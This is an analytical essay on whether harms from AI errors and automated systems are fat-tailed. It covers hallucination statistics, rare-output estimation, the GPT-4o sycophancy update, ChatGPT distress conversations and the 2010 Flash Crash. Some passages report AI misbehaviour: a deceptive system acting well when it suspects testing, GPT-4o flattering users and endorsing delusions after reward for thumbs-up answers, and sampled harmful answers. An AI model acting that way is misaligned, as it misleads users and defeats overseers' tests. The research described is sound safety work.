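Some of these errors follow from statistics alone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of future birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays never appeared. A model that gives dates as often as the text does will have to guess these, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right each time, so it will be wrong on about 20% of birthday questions. Memorising every fact that appears once, the strategy favoured under Feldman's theory, would not help with birthdays missing from the training text.

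The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples that are one-offs, W is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million examples, but just under 8% with one million. The simple rule that the error rate is at least the share of one-offs is therefore a good approximation only for very large datasets.

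The theorem covers base models, which have not yet been trained further to become chatbots. A chatbot can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". But nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for that answer, so a developer who trains for high scores will end up with a model that guesses.

Facts that appear only once in the training data can't explain all of Kandpal and colleagues' results. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, see no statistical reason for a base model to invent facts that tend to appear more than once. Yet BLOOM got more than 40% of questions wrong in some groups where each question had many relevant documents. Evidently, models can also fail to learn facts that appear repeatedly, and better models should do so less often.

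### What a wrong answer costs

In all of these studies, a wrong answer counts as one error, whether it concerns a minor poet's birthday or the dose of a drug. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests should penalize wrong answers. The model would be instructed to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and would lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one.

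The same formula also gives the confidence threshold for a given level of harm. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds c/(1 + c). That is 50% for a trivial question where c is 1, and 99.9% for a medical one where c is 999. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally reflect real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The thresholds they propose may therefore be arbitrary. Using them is a sensible way to discourage guessing, but it doesn't produce data on severity.

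Errors about rare facts might do more harm than other errors. *PhantomBench* points out that medicine and law are full of rare terms, and that people consult chatbots on these subjects because they lack expertise. Someone who can't spot a mistake is more likely to act on it.

An error about a common fact reaches more people than an error about a rare one. A model that gives the wrong dose for a popular painkiller could mislead thousands of users, while the wrong dose for a drug that 50 people take could mislead 50 at most. Errors about rare facts could therefore do more or less harm overall than errors about common ones, and accuracy scores can't show which.

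### One output in a billion

In much of the research on harmful answers, as in Angell and colleagues' work, "tail" means the small probability that a model will produce a specified bad output, even when the prompt is ordinary.

Suppose people send a model a billion queries a day, and each has a one in a billion chance of producing a particular bad output. On average the output will appear once a day, but a tester who tries a million queries has only a 0.1% chance of seeing it. (In a similar example with a million queries, Angell and colleagues approximate the daily chance of at least one harmful output as 1. That is the average number, but the chance is 63%.)

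These figures would be the same whether the output was an insulting limerick or an answer that caused one death each time. The losses would not be fat-tailed in either case.

The average would also be the same if one strange prompt in a billion always produced the bad output and no other prompt ever did. Developers who found that prompt could block it. If the risk were instead spread across a billion ordinary prompts, they couldn't block them all and would have to change the model or check its answers.

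### Fixing severity in advance

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has a research programme on estimating such probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an AI engineering assistant that might one day suggest something disastrous, such as building a doomsday device. The center's researchers assume that a "catastrophe detector" can label each suggestion as catastrophic or not, and they try to estimate the probability of a catastrophic one. The detector would give the same label to a plan that would kill a thousand people and a plan that would kill a billion, so in Taleb's terms it identifies a binary event and not a payoff. The researchers acknowledge that they do not yet know how to build a good enough detector.

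They have another reason to care about very small probabilities. A deceptive AI system might behave well whenever it suspects a test, but occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested. They argue that catastrophic actions are too complicated for a harmless system to take by accident, so even a tiny probability of one could show that a system is deceptive. On this view, the rare output matters as evidence, and the danger is what the system would do deliberately once it had the chance.

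The first experiments used harmless outputs, which were enough for testing ways to estimate small probabilities. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small models would produce a given token, which is a word or part of a word. They established the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then chose tokens at random from those with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model. The best methods searched for inputs that produced the token, then adjusted their estimates to account for the search.

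An underestimate may lead a developer to miss a real danger, while an overestimate may waste effort on a false alarm. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a score for comparing methods that lets the user decide how much worse one error is than the other. They find that the best method depends on this choice. A method that tends to overestimate does well when the score penalizes underestimates heavily.

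Their score also has an optional "rarity premium", which gives more weight to errors about rarer outputs. At one setting, an output that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much. Parulekar and Liu recommend the premium for some "safety-critical deployments", but rarity is a poor measure of danger. The premium would give a harmless one-in-a-billion typing error more weight than a one-in-a-million recipe for poison. Inverse-frequency weighting of chest X-rays has the same weakness. Users who know which outputs are dangerous could weight those directly.

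### Forecasting failures before release

Developers test a model on thousands of queries and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from the small test how the model will behave after release. They use each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer will show some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

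Their method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, rescales them with logarithms and fits a straight line relating them to the number of queries. Extending the line predicts the highest probability among many more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They did not forecast for sets more than a thousand times as large as the test, and they assumed that people would send the same kinds of query before and after release. That assumption is weakest for attackers, who change their approach when it fails.

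The power law that Jones and colleagues report describes how the logarithm of a probability changes with the number of queries. It isn't evidence of fat-tailed losses, because a probability can't exceed 1 and doesn't measure how severe a harm is. A query that always produces instructions for a mild irritant has a higher elicitation probability than one that occasionally produces instructions for nerve gas.

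Angell and colleagues show that checking only one answer per request can miss many harmful answers. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once in its most predictable mode. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

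Wording also mattered. Another small model, Phi-4, had about a one in a million chance of answering a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When the researchers had a chatbot rephrase the request 25 times, without trying to trick the model, one version raised the chance to 19%. A low probability for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that users will rarely see the answer.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when such forecasts go wrong. One cause is that the test can miss a group of dangerous inputs. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent crosses a small grid, and about 0.15% of the grids are full of traps. A test of 100 grids has an 86% chance of including no trap-filled grids, while 2,000 grids in later use will include about three on average. A line fitted only to the easy grids doesn't account for them. Koopman's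 test drivers have the same difficulty with kinds of surprise they haven't met.

### Different scores, different tails

Schwarzer and Niekum also looked at real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges with ChatGPT. They used four scores: the length of the reply, the probability that a reply would begin with a word from a list of offensive words, how improbable the reply's wording was on average, and how toxic an automatic classifier rated the text. The tails differed greatly between scores. Reply length, offensive words and toxicity all seemed to have an upper limit, so straight-line forecasts for them tended to be too high. The score for improbable wording fitted the standard theory better.

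The shape of the tail therefore depends on what the score measures, so a single study can't establish one shape for all of a model's behaviour. None of these four scores measures a loss. A long reply may be very useful, and an offensive word may do no harm in a conversation about a novel. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that the economic cost of failures may have a heavier tail than their scores do. Insurance losses make that a reasonable guess, but the conversations contain no cost data to test it.

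### The GPT-4o update

Answers that a model is likely to give can also cause harm. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

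OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. People often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Before release, the update looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery among its release checks and went ahead. The failure was common enough for the company to recognise it within days of release. Scoring a few hundred ordinary conversations for flattery might have been enough to catch it earlier, but a larger search for one-in-a-billion outputs would not have helped.

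The update changed the behaviour of every copy at once, as did the software release that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. This figure measures the company's reach, and neither of its two accounts estimates the harm. The harm may have been no more than an undeserved compliment for most users, but encouragement from a chatbot could have been dangerous for someone who was thinking of stopping their medication.

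If a hundred million people had each lost a minute to flattery, they would have lost about 190 years in total, though no one would have lost much individually. If the update had also led one in a million of those users to make a disastrous decision, there would have been a hundred disasters. Both totals are large because so many people use the same model, and neither requires an unusual prompt or a fat-tailed distribution of harm per person.

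### Users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI announced, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. According to OpenAI figures reported in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of more than 800 million weekly users. About 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

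OpenAI called conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare". The share of users, 0.15%, is only about one in 670, but it amounts to 1.2 million people. A developer who looked only at the share might give the problem little attention, while a reader who saw only the number of people might think that most ChatGPT conversations were about suicide. Neither figure measures how much danger each person was in, or whether talking to ChatGPT reduced or increased that danger. Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some may have found the conversation helpful.

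According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of ChatGPT's responses about suicide that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91% in tests. The remaining 9% would mean that 108,000 of the 1.2 million people a week were getting bad answers only if the test conversations were typical of real ones and each person received one answer. A response may also fall short of the standard without doing damage, or meet it and still not be enough to help.

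The Australian Psychological Society also mentions a family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. Establishing what the chatbot contributed would require the full conversations and evidence about the rest of the teenager's life. If the allegation is true, the harm was as severe as harm to one person can be, but it would still not be evidence of a fat tail, for the same reason that a fatal shark attack is not.

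Testers can also anticipate conversations with suicidal users. With 1.2 million such users a week, a developer can collect plenty of examples and ask clinicians what a good answer would be. Progress depends mainly on developers deciding to measure these conversations and finding out what happens to people afterwards.

### What would show that the losses are fat-tailed

So far, none of the three bodies of evidence supports the claim that severity is fat-tailed. To support it for rare facts, researchers would need to follow up a random sample of wrong answers, including the harmless ones, and record how common each fact was and how much harm the mistake did. The harm would have to keep increasing as the facts became rarer, as in the worked model. Most wrong answers probably do almost no harm, so the sample would have to be very large.

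Rare harmful answers could more plausibly lead to enormous losses. Instructions for a chemical weapon might lead to nothing, to a failed attempt or to thousands of deaths. But the outcome would depend on the attacker's skill, the materials and the target, none of which affects the probability that the model gives the instructions. To estimate the tail index, researchers would need casualty figures from many attacks and would need to know how much the model's answer added to what the attacker could have found elsewhere.

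For common conversations, researchers first need to compare the health over time of similar people who did and did not use a particular version of a chatbot. That would measure the harm to each person. The total harm from an update could have a fat tail even if the harm to each person did not, because some updates might affect a few users slightly and others might affect hundreds of millions badly. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Even if researchers could reliably estimate the harm from each one, five values would be far too few to estimate a tail index.

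## The 2010 Flash Crash: what turned one sale into an extreme loss

US exchanges record every trade to the second, so investigators could reconstruct the Flash Crash in far more detail than anyone can reconstruct the harm from a chatbot update. In autumn 2010, the staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the records of more than 15,000 trading accounts in the market where, according to the joint report, the crash began.

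### The sale and the fall

Share prices had been falling all day on 6 May 2010, partly because of bad economic and political news from Europe. By 2:42 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost almost 4%, according to the SEC (2011). The value of standing offers to buy E-mini futures also fell, from $6.0 billion to $2.7 billion, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a retrospective by SIFMA, a securities industry association.

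An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Someone who sells E-minis gains if the index falls, so an investor who owns shares can sell E-minis to offset possible losses, which is called hedging. At 2:32 p.m. on the day of the crash, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge.

The company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. This rule stops a large seller from swamping a quiet market, but it works only if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers.

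Much of the trading that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. They bought some of what the program sold, then quickly resold it, often to one another, which the joint report compares to a game of hot potato. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded about 140,000 contracts but reduced their holdings by only about 2,000, and the price fell 3%.

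The reselling counted as trading volume, so it made the program sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post about the joint report, attributes the crash to this loop. To see how strong the loop could be, suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads fast traders to trade r more. Total volume then settles at 10,000/(1 − 0.09(1 + r)) contracts a minute.

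| Further trades per contract sold (r) | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,000 | 990 |
| 5 | 21,700 | 1,960 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| above 10.1 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The program sells at a modest pace if no contracts are resold, but nine times as fast if each contract is resold nine times, even though its instructions and the number of outside traders are the same.

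The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace, the program alone could have used them up in about 24 seconds. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed the price steadied, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

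### Shares at one cent

Meanwhile, the fall had spread to shares. Some traders bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, or shares in funds that track the S&P 500, to profit from the difference in price. Their trades supported the E-mini's price but pushed share prices down.

Many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had programmed their systems to pause after sudden price moves, so that staff could check for faulty data or unexpected losses. The pause protected each firm, but when many firms paused together, sellers found few buyers. Waymo's cars caused a similar problem when many of them stopped at once during the San Francisco power cut.

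Some shares therefore kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. According to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture, and orders then went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. At 2:47:54 Accenture traded at one cent. Such prices came from "stub quotes", which are offers to buy at a cent or sell at an absurdly high price. Firms posted them because they had to quote some price, and never expected anyone to accept.

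### Was the sale a rare input?

The 2021 safety agenda blamed the crash on systems overreacting to "market aberrations". The sale itself is the obvious candidate, because it produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position in 2010.

But the joint report found two other sales at least as large in the previous 12 months, and neither caused a crash. One was by the same company, whose staff entered some of the orders by hand and used several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the company sold the same number in about 20 minutes, in a market that was already short of buyers.

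Any afternoon is unprecedented if described in enough detail, so the combination of a large order, a program that ignored prices and a nervous market doesn't by itself count as a rare input. A better test is whether some program misclassified its input, as a car might mistake a worker's stop sign for a permanent one. The selling program measured volume correctly and sold 9% of it, as instructed, so the problem was the instruction.

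Unfamiliar conditions don't seem to have disrupted the fast traders' programs either. Kirilenko and colleagues compared how these traders' holdings moved with prices, second by second, on 6 May and on the three days before, and found no significant change while prices were falling. The slower traders who usually act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers did change their behaviour, and the joint report found that fewer of them were active. A 13-minute fall is a small sample, so the test could have missed a modest change among the fast traders. The fast traders also sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price dropped further. Still, their usual way of trading was probably enough to make the crash worse.

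Most of the systems involved did not use machine learning. The selling program followed a fixed formula, and the stub quotes and automatic pauses followed simple rules. Some fast traders may have used models fitted to past data, but their code is not public. A fixed formula has no training set in which an input could be under-represented, so the Flash Crash provides almost no evidence about how learned models handle rare inputs. It provides much better evidence about what can happen when many fast automated systems react to one another, which learned systems could also do.

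### Disputes about the cause

Many people in the industry thought the regulators had put too much weight on one seller. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants rejected the regulators' explanation and that the media had named the seller as Waddell & Reed. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that the regulators had highlighted one firm during their investigation because it sold but did not buy between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m.

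CME Group (2010) gave the most detailed objection. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the E-minis traded that day. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and a customer's legitimate hedge, but nobody seems to dispute its numbers.

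The 5% figure is misleadingly low because fast traders inflated total sales by passing the same contracts around. By Kirilenko and colleagues' count, investors who were building large short or long positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought while prices were falling. The program sold about 35,000 in the same period. Without it, and if everyone else had behaved the same way, these investors' purchases and sales would have roughly balanced.

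CME Group's point about the rising market is stronger. After the pause, the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, and the price went up. The pace of selling therefore can't explain the fall by itself, and the number of willing buyers mattered at least as much.

Other researchers have tried to explain why the buyers left. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that "order-flow toxicity", which measures how likely it is that the people placing orders know something the firms trading with them don't, was abnormally high for hours before the crash. Firms lose money when they trade with better-informed people, so they tend to withdraw. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the trading that normally keeps E-minis and S&P 500 funds at matching prices may have broken down. Both explanations are compatible with a large sale as the trigger.

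Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, became another suspect when he was arrested in April 2015. He later pleaded guilty to wire fraud and "spoofing", which his lawyers at Dechert (2020) describe as placing orders to affect prices rather than to trade. A large fake order to sell can make other traders think the price is about to fall. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his bogus trades "may have contributed" to the crash. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention rather than jail, partly because he had helped the government identify other cheats.

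Fortune's *Soon to be extradited flash crash trader faces 350 years in jail* (2016) reports that the British judge in Sarao's extradition case doubted his alleged role in the crash and noted that 6 May was only one of 400 trading days in the American charges. If Sarao did much the same on all 400 days, spoofing was a common input to this market and coincided with a crash only once. Slashdot's *Whatever Happened to the 'Flash Crash' Trader?* also quotes an account by the journalist Liam Vaughan in which Sarao logged off a minute before prices plunged. His earlier orders could still have driven some buyers away, but they don't explain well why 6 May was so different from the other 399 days.

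### What the trillion dollars measured

Almost every account of the crash mentions a loss of about a trillion dollars. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-774*, one speaker called it a "$1 trillion, 15-minute or 21-minute loss". The figure is a fall in market value, which is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares. If a company has a billion shares and a few hundred of them trade at $38 instead of $40, its market value drops by $2 billion. If the next trade is at $40, the market value recovers, and only the people who sold at $38 have lost money.

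Most of the trillion dollars came back in this way. The Dow fell almost 600 points in about five minutes and regained almost 600 in the minutes that followed. The remaining loss was roughly what the Dow had lost that day before the plunge.

The losses fell on people who sold near the bottom, including many small investors with stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell a share once its price drops to a chosen level. It usually doesn't guarantee that price, so an investor who wanted to sell at $36 might get $20 if there were no better offers. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said in a speech that $2 billion of these orders were triggered within half an hour, according to notes taken by the brokerage Themis Trading. Her illustrative estimate of the losses was 10% of that amount, or $200 million. This is a five-thousandth of a trillion dollars, though it leaves out everyone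 who sold without a stop-loss order.

In an interview with Schapiro, Marketplace (2011) mentioned listeners who had also received huge tax bills because their stop-loss orders had sold shares they meant to keep.

Most of what the sellers lost went to the buyers, who got the shares cheaply. Schapiro said it had been a "very profitable day" for high-frequency traders, according to ICI's *SEC Chairman* (2011).

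Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds, all at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Anyone who had sold Accenture for a cent got their shares back. So did an investor who had sold a $40 share for $15, but one who had sold it for $17 was left with a 57.5% loss. Cancellation could also hurt a trader who had bought that share at $15 and resold it at $30, because the purchase might be cancelled while the sale stood.

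The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on how one measures it. An analyst who listed the Flash Crash among financial disasters as a trillion-dollar loss would estimate a much fatter tail than one who listed the investors' lasting losses.

### How feedback sets the size

Even a temporary fall of this size needs an explanation, since the sale was worth only $4.1 billion. Feedback can provide one. Suppose an identical sale pushes prices down by 0.1% every day. The fall sets off stop-loss orders and drives away buyers, which causes a further fall f times as large, and that causes another. The total is

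0.1% × (1 + f + f² + …) = 0.1%/(1 − f).

Prices fall by 0.2% if f is 0.5, by 1% if it is 0.9, and by 5% if it is 0.98. The market's condition determines how far prices fall once the sale starts the decline.

This kind of feedback can produce a fat tail from identical inputs. If f varies from day to day and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance that the total fall is more than L times the first push is 1/L, a power law with a tail index of 1. Real markets are much calmer than this, and no price can fall by more than 100%, so the formula fails for very large falls. Still, as with forest fires near a critical density of trees, the risk of an extreme loss depends on how often f gets close to 1, which a catalogue of unusual sales would not reveal.

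Several things probably raised f on 6 May. The selling program ignored the price, so it did not slow down when the price fell. Fast traders all kept their holdings small, so they tended to resell at the same time. Firms' automatic pauses removed buyers just as prices were dropping. Speed made all of this worse. A pension fund would have had time during a five-hour sale to notice that shares were cheap and buy some, but the steepest part of the crash lasted only a few minutes.

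US markets also had few limits on how far a price could move. They already had a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses all trading after a large fall, but its lowest threshold was 10% and the Dow fell only about 9%. No similar rule covered single shares across all the venues where they traded, so Accenture's share price could fall to one cent.

### Limits that ignore the cause

The exchange's five-second pause is an example of such a limit. The software checked whether a chain of stop orders was about to move the E-mini by more than six index points, or about 0.6%. It could do this without identifying the seller, detecting spoofing or having any record of a similar day. CME Group credits the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders. The price reversed at that moment, which supports this explanation, but this is a single case and CME Group is judging its own safeguard.

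Soon after the crash, the SEC worked with exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far. Price bands later replaced these pauses. They prevent trades outside a range around the recent average price, typically 5% either way for large companies. If Accenture's average price had been $40, nobody could have sold it for less than $38, so a stop-loss order would have cost its owner at most $2 a share instead of nearly $40. The band moves with the average, so a share can still lose half its value, but it falls more slowly, which gives buyers time to arrive.

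Adding unusual examples to training data, such as simulated fund sales, fake orders and stub quotes, would probably reduce a trading model's mistakes in those situations. In the worked model, this lowers the error rate in the categories the developer has thought of, whereas a price band lowers the loss from a failure in every category, including those nobody has thought of. Market-wide circuit breakers paused US trading four times in March 2020 as COVID-19 spread, although nobody had designed them for a pandemic.

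The pauses did not stop shares from losing about a third of their value that spring, because investors had good reason to think companies were worth less. A pause can only prevent the part of a fall that comes from haste and missing buyers. It also blocks people who urgently need to sell, and traders who see a pause coming may rush to sell before it starts. A pause in one venue may also send the selling to others, as happened with Accenture, so venues have to coordinate.

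A limit must also apply to the loss it is meant to prevent. Trading pauses for individual shares were already in force when Knight Capital's faulty software began placing orders in August 2012. They didn't save the company, because it was trading well over a hundred shares and most never moved far enough to trigger a pause. A cap on its total spending would have applied even if prices barely moved.
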